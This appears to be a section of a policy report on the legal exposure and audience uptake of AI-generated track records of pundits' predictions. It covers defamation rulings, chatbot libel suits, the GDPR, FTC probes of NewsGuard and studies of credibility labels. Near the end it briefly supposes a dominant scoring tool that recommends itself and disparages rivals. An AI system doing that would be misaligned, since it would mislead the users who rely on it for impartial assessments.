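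*Seaton v. TripAdvisor LLC* (2013) shows where courts might draw the line between opinion and a false statement of fact. TripAdvisor put the Grand Resort in Tennessee first on its list of the "2011 Dirtiest Hotels", and the owner, Kenneth Seaton, sued for $10 million. The Sixth Circuit found that "dirtiest" was an obvious exaggeration and that TripAdvisor had made clear the list came from travellers' reports. Seaton complained that the order of the ten hotels didn't match their percentages of negative reviews, but the court said that even a flawed method doesn't turn a subjective ranking into a false statement of fact. It compared the list to a Moody's credit rating, which another panel had called a "predictive opinion" based on subjective weights.

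But TripAdvisor also reported in its entry that 87% of reviewers did not recommend the hotel. Hale's 38% is more like that number than like the word "dirtiest". At the hearing, Seaton's lawyer argued that TripAdvisor had misreported its users' survey answers and relied on reviews it didn't disclose. The judges left both points open because they weren't in the written complaint, so a publisher who misreports its own verdicts can't rely on this ruling.

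### Suits over labels and reliability scores

Fact-checking labels are closer to individual verdicts. In September 2020 John Stossel, an American journalist, posted a video on Facebook that blamed California's forest fires mainly on bad policy but acknowledged that climate change had made things worse. Facebook added a "Missing Context" label linking to an article, which rated as misleading the claim that the fires were caused by poor management, "Not by climate change". Stossel said he had never claimed that. He sued over this label and a "Partly False" label on a second video, and said his monthly advertising revenue had fallen from about $10,000 to $5,500.

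In *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed both of Stossel's claims and granted the anti-SLAPP motions. It rejected the claim about the first video for three reasons. The label was the reviewers' subjective judgment. The fact-checkers had attributed the disputed message to the video, not to Stossel personally, and a reviewer could reasonably find that message in it. The article also disclosed the facts behind its assessment, and Stossel didn't say any were false. The article on the second video listed specific statements and explained what was wrong with each, and Stossel again identified no false fact in the explanation.

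Publishers of automated track records have less legal protection when they attribute claims to people. They put the rewritten claim under the speaker's name, so they can't easily argue that they were only describing a video. If the software turned a speaker's hypothetical example into a forecast, as happened to David Friedberg on *All-In*, the speaker can also point to the exact words it changed.

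Candace Owens, a conservative commentator, sued the fact-checking company Lead Stories over two labels it put on one of her Facebook posts. In March 2020 she had written that officials were overstating deaths from COVID-19, and Lead Stories marked the post "False" and added "Hoax Alert". Facebook later stopped her from running advertisements because her page had repeatedly shared content that fact-checkers rated false.

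In *Owens v. Lead Stories, LLC* (2021), the Delaware Superior Court compared Owens's post with the evidence instead of simply calling the "False" label an opinion. Owens had relied on an article by a British pathologist, but it concerned British deaths and explained that countries count them differently. Her post also called obesity the leading killer in America, while her own tweet, included in the same post, named heart disease. She had therefore not shown that the label was untrue. The judge treated "Hoax Alert" as exaggeration that readers wouldn't take as an accusation of deliberate fraud.

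The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in February 2022, in an order reprinted in the *Owens Appendix* (2022). The *Owens Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2022) then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to consider whether calling something a hoax implies false facts, but the Court did not take the case. As the contrast with Stossel's case shows, one judge may treat a verdict as a matter of judgment while another may ask whether it was correct, so a publisher needs evidence that would satisfy both.

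NewsGuard rates the reliability of news outlets from 0 to 100. Its journalists write the ratings, which the company sells to advertisers and shows to people who install its software, according to Reason's *Federal Judge Tosses Defamation Lawsuit Against NewsGuard*. NewsGuard gave Consortium News 47.5 and warned readers that the site "generally fails to maintain basic standards of accuracy and accountability". The New York Sun's *A Federal Lawsuit Accuses the Government of Helping Suppress ‘Anti-U.S.’ News* reports that the warning cited false claims about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Consortium News sued NewsGuard and the US government, arguing that NewsGuard's work with the military's Cyber Command had made the company part of an official effort to suppress criticism of American foreign policy. NewsGuard answered that the site had scored poorly on the company's published criteria.

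A federal judge in New York dismissed Consortium News's suit against NewsGuard and the US government in 2025. Lauria, the site's editor, writes in *Consortium News’ Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG* (2025) that the judge found neither a false statement by NewsGuard nor a sufficient connection between its ratings and the government. Consortium News then paid $65,000 towards NewsGuard's legal fees.

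The raters won all six cases, but these aren't a random sample of disputes. When a publisher removes a score after a lawyer's letter or pays to settle, there is no ruling to cite.

### Why an invented quotation is the greatest risk

Hale could challenge the score, one of the verdicts behind it, or a quotation on the page. A different kind of evidence would settle each dispute.

| Published item | Example | What Hale could use against it |
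|---|---|---|
| Score | "Right on 38% of predictions" | A correct count, or predictions that the wording seems to cover but the site left out |
| Verdict | "Wrong: the bank did not fail by June" | A record showing that it did |
| Quotation | "The bank will fail by June" | The recording, if she said "could fail" |

The score is usually the safest of the three to publish because it depends on choices about what to include and how much weight to give each item. A verdict is riskier when the outcome is a matter of record, though a judge may still treat a disputed reading of "fail" as opinion.

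An invented or misattributed quotation is the riskiest error, because a recording can prove that the person never said the words. It also removes the defence that the score is an opinion based on disclosed facts, since the disclosed quotation is false. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that altering a quotation isn't enough to show that a writer knowingly published a falsehood, unless the change materially alters the meaning. Removing an "um" is harmless under this rule, but removing "if rates stay high" from a forecast may not be. Because a model's rewrite can drop such a condition, a publisher should never put the rewrite in quotation marks.

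The quotation must still harm Hale's reputation. Attributing a mistaken oil forecast to her is less dangerous than attributing a remark that praises political violence. Accusations of dishonesty are also more dangerous than findings of error. A system that checks outcomes can support "Hale was wrong about the bank," but it has no evidence for "Hale misled her listeners about the bank," which is an accusation about what she knew, much like the one in the *Milkovich* column.

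### False statements written by AI

OpenAI won the first American ruling on a chatbot's false accusation, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia trial court in May 2025. In 2023 a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it answered that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. The journalist soon realised that the answer was false and published nothing. The court found that, given the warnings and the context, the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. It also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters could not recover damages.

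A website that publishes track records would have a weaker defence on the first ground. The chatbot warned the journalist about errors, and the journalist could check its answer against the court papers. Hale's readers see a finished verdict on a site that presents itself as a checker. A notice at the bottom of the page saying "AI can make mistakes" would be a weak defence for a verdict of "wrong" in bold red.

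Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025, saying that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His main argument was that the chatbot kept making false statements about him after he had repeatedly complained to Meta. The two sides settled that August without a ruling on whether Meta was liable, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware, saying that its models had made false accusations against him, including of sexual assault. Google asked the court to dismiss the case in November.

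In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company sued in 2025 because Google's AI summaries had shown people a claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. Its case is stronger than Walters's in one respect, because Walters could not show that anyone had believed the accusation against him. Wolf River also will not need to prove actual malice to establish liability if the courts treat it as a private figure. By the end of 2025 no American court had awarded damages for a defamatory statement by a chatbot.

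Google and TripAdvisor can often rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Sixth Circuit noted that TripAdvisor wasn't liable for its users' comments. But when a publisher's software writes a verdict on a public figure, that verdict is probably the publisher's own statement, so Section 230 is an unreliable defence.

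### What fault means when nobody wrote the verdict

Software has no knowledge or doubts in the legal sense, so a court would look at what the people who built the system, ran it and decided to publish knew or doubted. If they publish 10,000 verdicts from an automated judge with a known 5% error rate, they can expect about 500 to be wrong, but they don't know which ones. The Georgia court did not treat OpenAI's general awareness that its model makes mistakes as proof that the company was reckless about the statement on Walters.

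If, however, an audit found that the judge was wrong on 40% of verdicts about company failures, and the publisher kept publishing them without review, Hale could argue that the publisher had good reason to doubt the verdict on her bank forecast. Never testing the system may not protect a publisher either. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice, and a private person could argue that the failure to test was negligent.

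A correction request warns the publisher of a specific error. Suppose nobody at the company knows it has misquoted Hale until Monday, when she sends a recording that shows she said "could fail". Anyone who reads her message then knows about the mistake. American courts generally judge malice at the time of publication, and in *Sullivan* the newspaper's failure to print a retraction was not enough to prove it. But an automated site publishes repeatedly. If it recalculates Hale's score on Wednesday and issues a new page with the same false quotation, she can argue that the company published it knowingly or recklessly.

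An unsupported complaint doesn't have the same effect. A publisher who checks the recording and finds that Hale did say "will fail" has more reason to believe the verdict than before. Publishers put themselves at risk when they send complaints to an inbox that nobody reads, or let the same model reject them automatically. A plaintiff who doesn't request a correction may also recover less. Georgia law, for example, requires a request before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages for libel, and Walters hadn't made one.

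### Britain and the European Union

Hale would have an easier case on truth in England, because the publisher has to prove that a defamatory statement is substantially true. Under the Defamation Act 2013, she must first show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. An investment adviser might lose her clients over a 38% score, but the same score might do little harm to the reputation of a comedian who also predicts elections.

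Section 3 of the Act protects honest opinion if the statement indicates its basis and an honest person could have held the opinion on facts that existed at the time. A page that shows all 50 verdicts would indicate the basis much better than a bare percentage. But the defence fails if the publisher didn't hold the opinion. The Act predates automated scoring systems and doesn't settle whether a publisher holds an opinion when no person has read the verdict. Having an editor approve the verdict would remove the doubt.

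Section 4 protects publication on a matter of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. A publisher who checked the recording and asked Hale for comment can support that belief with records, but one who released thousands of verdicts without reading them would find it harder. A 2010 federal law also stops US courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards, though it doesn't protect an American publisher's assets or staff in Britain.

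The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Hale a way to complain even if her reputation is unharmed. A score attached to her name is personal data. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and Article 16 lets people demand corrections. If two predictions marked "not yet known" have since come true, an old score may be out of date even though it was right when published. Hale can use these rules to challenge the quotation, the date or the outcome, but not to make a fair, unfavourable assessment favourable.

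Article 9 restricts the use of data that reveals political opinions. It makes an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, which should cover a politician's speech. The exception is less certain to cover an inference. If the software labels Hale a conservative based on her forecasts and adds this to her profile, she hasn't made that label public herself. A publisher who wants to compare accuracy by party would be safer using declared party membership than an inferred label.

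Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Publishing a score for curious readers probably isn't such a decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The company that made Hale's score would face a similar issue if a platform automatically cut her audience because she fell below 40%, or if an employer rejected her for that reason.

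Article 85 of the GDPR requires each member state to reconcile data protection with free expression and to provide exemptions for journalism where necessary. The Court of Justice defines journalism broadly, and held in 2019 that a person who posted a video on YouTube might qualify without being a professional journalist. A public site that investigates claims and explains its verdicts has a good argument for the exemption. The case is weaker for Forethought's idea of selling assessments to finance companies, because a private product for traders does little to inform the public. Exemptions depend on national law, so the publisher of one database can have different duties in different countries.

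Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, when in fact it relies on donations. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court issued a preliminary order requiring xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine. German law allows such an order without proof that the publisher was at fault. What the company knew was central to Walters's case, but a publisher can't avoid this kind of order by showing that no one there knew the statement was false.

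The EU's 2024 anti-SLAPP directive also protects people who take part in public debate from abusive civil lawsuits with a cross-border element. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make claimants provide security for costs, and penalise those who bring abusive cases. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the directive into national law. It wouldn't stop Hale from suing over a quotation she can disprove, because that claim isn't manifestly unfounded.

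### When the government investigates a rater

Publishers of scores can face government investigations as well as private lawsuits. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, demanded documents from NewsGuard as part of an investigation into possible advertising boycotts. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already criticised the company. The FTC is concerned that advertisers and agencies may have acted together to withhold money from news outlets on political grounds, using ratings as a shared blacklist. Competitors who agree not to deal with someone can break competition law, even if each could lawfully have made the same choice alone.

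The FTC also approved a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that restrict how the combined company can steer advertising away from publishers. NewsGuard argues that the agency worded the final conditions to stop Omnicom from using its ratings. In February 2026, NewsGuard sued the FTC, arguing that the investigation and the conditions punish it for protected speech. It describes its criteria as apolitical and says that advertisers decide what to do with the scores. It also argues that the FTC's demand for documents is too broad and amounts to an unjustified search.

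Competitors can use even an honest score to coordinate, but officials who dislike a score can also use a competition inquiry to make publishing it expensive. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech. Consortium News accused NewsGuard of serving the government, which later investigated NewsGuard.

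A publisher of track records would attract scrutiny under competition law and political pressure if advertisers, platforms or broadcasters used its scores to exclude people. It can reduce the competition risk by selling information without recommending a shared cut-off or coordinating what its customers do. This does little against political pressure, although publishing its rules for choosing whom to score would give it some evidence that it didn't choose people by party.

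### Reducing the exposure

The most useful precaution is to accompany every claim with the original words, a link to the recording, and enough of the surrounding conversation to show whether the claim was conditional or a joke. This helps the publisher find a false quotation before Hale does. The software's rewrite should appear separately, labelled as an interpretation.

Publishers can also word the score more exactly. "Our system marked 19 of 50 resolved predictions from this podcast right, as of 1 December 2026" is easier to defend than "right on 38% of predictions". It reports the method's output, as Forethought suggests, and implies nothing about forecasts the system didn't examine. But it doesn't excuse a false verdict, because readers will still take "marked wrong" to mean Hale was wrong. Publishing the selection rules, the treatment of vague claims and the measured error rate gives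 readers a basis for disagreeing with the score.

A human reviewer should check adverse verdicts before they go online, and the publisher should keep the evidence for each decision on file. At the 13 minutes per question that FutureSearch's expert needed, checking Hale's 31 "wrong" verdicts would take nearly seven hours, which is expensive for a system that otherwise costs a few dollars per person scored. A publisher who can't afford this could review only quotations, accusations of dishonesty and verdicts about private individuals, and leave other doubtful claims unscored. The reviewer should also check a sample of the favourable verdicts, because correcting only the adverse ones will bias the score upwards.

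Asking Hale to respond before publication can reveal a missing recording or an interpretation that nobody considered. Her reply should appear beside the verdict even if the publisher disagrees with it, and silence shouldn't lower her score. After publication, a named person needs to answer correction requests within a stated time and suspend a disputed quotation while checking it. If Hale proves that two verdicts should have been "right", the publisher has to change the score from 38% to 42% everywhere it appears, including in rankings and data sent to customers. The publisher also has to keep a dated note of the mistake.

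## Whether audiences use published scores

Even a carefully calculated published score gives a speaker a reason to be more accurate only if somebody acts on it. For example, viewers might stop watching, a producer might invite someone else, or a platform might show the speaker's posts to fewer people.

### Ways to reach an audience

Most Americans approve of fact-checking, but far fewer seek it out. American Press Institute's *New research on political fact-checking* describes a study in which more than eight in ten Americans viewed fact-checking favourably. Poynter (2018) reports on a study that recorded the web browsing of 2,525 Americans in the last five weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. About 27% visited a fact-checking website, roughly the same share as visited a fake news site.

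A publisher who puts scores on a website depends on readers to wonder about a speaker and look up the score. Other ways of delivering scores require less effort from readers but more from someone else.

| Route | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Readers look up the speaker | The site that grades *All-In* |
| Browser extension | Readers install it once | NewsGuard's coloured shields |
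| Platform label | The platform agrees to show it | Community notes on X |
| Data feed | Another company builds the scores into its software | A chatbot that answers questions about an economist (hypothetical) |

Forethought compares the data feed to weather satellite data, which almost nobody looks at but which improves the forecasts many people rely on. However, the publisher no longer controls how the scores are presented, so a chatbot could repeat "right on 38% of predictions" and leave out the margin of error.

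A platform can also affect a speaker's income directly, as John Stossel said Facebook's labels did to his.

### Ratings of politicians

The most direct evidence that a track record changes opinions comes from three experiments that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan ran with Dartmouth College students in 2016 and 2017. Some participants saw fact-checks of individual statements by politicians, while others saw a summary of the ratings a politician had received. Horiuchi and Nyhan (2017) report in *Homegrown 'fake news' is a bigger problem than Russian propaganda* that people who saw the summaries viewed the legislators less favourably and rated their statements as less accurate, but they don't say how large the differences were.

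They recommend summaries as a way to make repeated falsehoods more damaging to the politicians who tell them, but acknowledge that fact-checkers don't choose statements at random. This selection is a serious problem if summaries are persuasive, because a misleadingly low score would presumably reduce a politician's support as much as a deserved one.

Correcting individual statements seems to affect a politician's reputation less. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) tested corrections of claims that Donald Trump made in a convention speech and a general election debate. The corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but had no measurable effect on their attitudes toward him. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) concluded that correcting falsehoods one at a time may not change the broader false beliefs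 behind them.

The format may explain why the summaries hurt politicians and the corrections didn't, since one false statement is easier to excuse than a long list. But familiarity could also be the reason. Nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump, while many participants probably knew little about the legislators. If so, a score would do the most damage to little-known people, such as first-time podcast guests, and the least to the famous pundits whom the makers of these systems most want to hold to account.

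### The NewsGuard field test

In the experiments on politicians, researchers showed people the ratings directly. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of ratings that appear during ordinary browsing. They used NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a green shield beside links to news sites that score at least 60 out of 100 and a red one beside links to sites that score less. This is close to the widget Forethought proposes, except that it rates outlets instead of people.

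The researchers surveyed 3,862 American adults in late May and early June 2020, and 3,337 of them again later in June. They paid a random group to install the extension. They also had browsing records for 968 participants, which showed the news sites these people visited.

The labels made no detectable difference on average. People who had them visited about as many unreliable sites as people who didn't, and trusted the media no more. They were also just as likely to believe false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to detect a very small change in reading habits, about 9% of a standard deviation.

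Most participants kept the software. In the group asked to install it, 95% had it running at the start, and 80% also passed a second check in the last week. Most of those who installed it felt neutral or positive about it. But more than 65% of the people with browsing records had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the test, and the average score of the sites people read was already 87.6. Many participants also rarely saw several labels together, because the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

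The 10% of participants with the worst reading habits did seem to improve. The average score of the news they read rose by 5.4% while the labels worked, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version stopped working. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these readers gradually learned which sites to avoid. However, the group had only about 97 people, split between those with and without the extension, and the researchers looked for the effect after their planned tests had found nothing. They call the result suggestive.

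Scores for individuals might have more room to help. CNN and Fox News both had green shields from NewsGuard, so someone who read only those two had nothing to improve by its standard, but might still follow a columnist who is usually wrong. But people may pay little attention to who is speaking. Horiuchi and Nyhan describe an experiment in which participants read a false news excerpt about American health insurance. Regardless of their own politics, participants found it about equally believable whether the researchers attributed it to Fox or CNN.

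Earlier experiments cited by Aslett and colleagues found that a rating beside a mock article can change how true the article seems. Such ratings may influence people who are concentrating on them but have little effect on people scrolling through a feed. A publisher who tests a new score only in a survey will probably overestimate its influence.

### Trust in verdicts by AI

Readers might react differently to a verdict when they know that software produced it. In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans online and showed them a simulated social media feed of true and false political statements, which they could interact with as they would on a real platform. In Hegemann (2025), *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, AI fact-checks reduced participants' likelihood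 of sharing false posts by other Republicans more than traditional fact-checks did.

This is encouraging for automated scoring, because Republicans tend to view fact-checking journalists less favourably than Democrats do. But the experiment tested verdicts on single posts, so it doesn't show whether people would accept an AI's rating of a politician they support. It also included no Democrats. Any advantage could disappear if a well-known AI judge gave low scores to one party's leading figures, because people would then have a reason to see it as partisan too.

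### Pundit trackers that closed

Several people have built public track records for pundits and then given up. Hubdub, a prediction market, ran a site called Punditwatch that tracked a few popular commentators and closed in September 2008. The following spring, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski announced a replacement in *Wrong Tomorrow* (Idle Words, 2009). He had been struck by an economist's forecast of a 20% chance of a depression, which neither outcome could prove wrong. He wanted a simple list of predictions and outcomes that would hold pundits accountable and perhaps press the media to stop reporting expert predictions as news.

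Users of Wrong Tomorrow submitted predictions with links to their sources, and the site's staff marked them true or false by hand. In the LessWrong discussion *Wrong Tomorrow*, one reader warned that a dozen failed predictions might be only the wackiest 1% of what a pundit had said, and doubted that anyone could do better without a large paid staff. Another thought the site would make an important contribution if it managed to evaluate everything it had promised to.

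According to *Prediction Markets*, an essay by a user of Cegłowski's public registry of predictions, the expected surge of contributions never came, moderation fell far behind, and the server eventually went offline to make way for Cegłowski's other projects. The user, who had already copied some of the predictions elsewhere, concluded that "no one cares" about such a registry. Cegłowski does not appear to have published his own explanation.

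PunditTracker, co-founded by Sanjay Ayer, was another attempt a few years later. *Pundit Tracker* (2013) describes the site's complaint that the media have no institutional memory, which lets pundits advertise the occasional hit and forget the misses. The site also collected pundits' excuses, such as having been "simply too early". It has closed as well, and its founders don't appear to have said why.

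### Too little labour or too little demand

Automation would have solved Wrong Tomorrow's backlog. PolitiFact needed $625,000 in grants to fund PunditFact, its project to check pundits and talk-show hosts, for two years (Hollyfield 2013, *PolitiFact to launch PunditFact, checking pundits and media figures*). At the prices Forethought assumes, a language model could check 500 claims for each of at least 6,250 people for the same money. This comparison overstates the savings, because PunditFact's journalists also wrote articles and an automated site still needs people to audit its verdicts. Even so, a publisher no longer needs thousands of volunteers to keep a record up to date.

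Software can't make people want the record, though. Wrong Tomorrow may have lacked contributions because interested readers were too busy to submit predictions, or because few readers were interested. Evidence from PredictionBook, a site where people register and judge predictions, points towards the second explanation. One user had entered more than 1,600 of the site's roughly 4,250 predictions, or about 38%, and reports in *Prediction Markets* that efforts to recruit others had little success.

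People like predictions. In Mother Jones' *Nobody Really Cares About Political Predictions* (2012), a political writer noticed that emphatic predictions got more links and tweets, and that friends and relatives always asked how the latest political conflict would turn out. But people who enjoy hearing a confident forecast may have no interest in checking later whether it was right. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* observes that many people now attach probabilities to their forecasts so that others can score them, but that pundits never adopted the habit, and audiences kept treating them as authorities after they had been wrong.

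An automated site that stayed complete for several years would test demand better than any of these, because if it failed, a backlog could not be the reason. Its publisher would need to count returning visitors and ask producers and editors whether they had consulted the site before inviting a guest.

### Starting with specialists

Specialists may adopt the scores before the public does. Besides selling to finance companies, Forethought proposes a private version for employers, so that managers know whose forecasts to listen to. It also proposes tools for researchers that track which kinds of study tend to replicate. The employer version needs very few readers, because the managers who see the scores also decide on promotions.

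Investors already use ratings of stock analysts, so there is demand from specialists who can make money from better forecasts. But a trader who pays for a score would prefer that nobody else had it. A private rating of chief executives could help that trader without giving the executives any reason to change, unless they knew about it or saw their company's share price react less to their promises. So even if specialists used the scores, that wouldn't necessarily lead to the public accountability that Forethought wants.

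However, Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from speakers who fear looking bad, not from readers who look up scores. The warning letters that Nyhan and Reifler sent to state legislators are some evidence for this, because they contained no published score. The NewsGuard experiment isn't evidence against it, because Aslett and colleagues measured readers' behavior, not whether news outlets improved.

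The number of people who use a score may matter less than what they control. Suppose a commentator with a cautious style gets 100 television invitations a year, and bold but unreliable predictions would raise this to 110. If the producers who send 5% of those invitations refuse to book people with low scores, the bold style still brings in about 104. If they send 20%, it brings in only 88. Caution brings more invitations once slightly more than 9% of them depend on the score. A few dozen producers could account for that share, even if no viewers look up scores. But producers also want guests who attract an audience, and confident predictions help guests do that.

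### Rival scorers

If scores start to affect people's careers, those who score badly will have a reason to support a different scorer. Cheap software makes this easier. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that a good tool for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and expertise to build, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. As AI takes over the development work, builders will mainly need computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy.

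Rival scorers can reach opposite conclusions without inventing any facts. Suppose a senator makes 100 predictions, of which 40 are clearly right, 30 clearly wrong and 30 arguable. A friendly scorer who gives credit for the arguable ones publishes 70%. A hostile scorer who counts them as failures publishes 40%, and one who leaves them out publishes 57%. The gap could be wider if each scorer also chose which predictions to include.

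A scorer with an obvious political allegiance may still persuade readers. In an online experiment with 216 people, *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found that openly partisan fact-checkers could reduce belief in false political claims. The effect was stronger when the claims suited the participants' own ideology. This is encouraging when the corrections are accurate, but it also suggests that a partisan scorer could persuade people with a skewed selection of claims. The experiment didn't test what people believe when two scorers contradict each other.

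Forethought also worries about the opposite outcome, in which one scorer becomes too dominant. People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others use, so a mediocre early product could become hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself and disparages its competitors. Forethought still favours getting early versions into use, because some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway.

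X attaches a community note to a post only if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. A platform could apply the same rule to rival scores. This would keep out ratings that please only one side, but it would probably also hide accurate low scores for divisive politicians, because their supporters would vote those scores down.

Forethought's preferred remedy is open auditing, perhaps by organisations that can't afford to build a scorer but have better incentives than the companies that can. For the senator, an auditor could show that the three scorers agree on 70 predictions and differ only in how they treat the other 30. A reader could then check a few of those 30 and decide which treatment was fairest. This takes more effort than installing a browser extension, so journalists and the senator's opponents are the most likely to do it.
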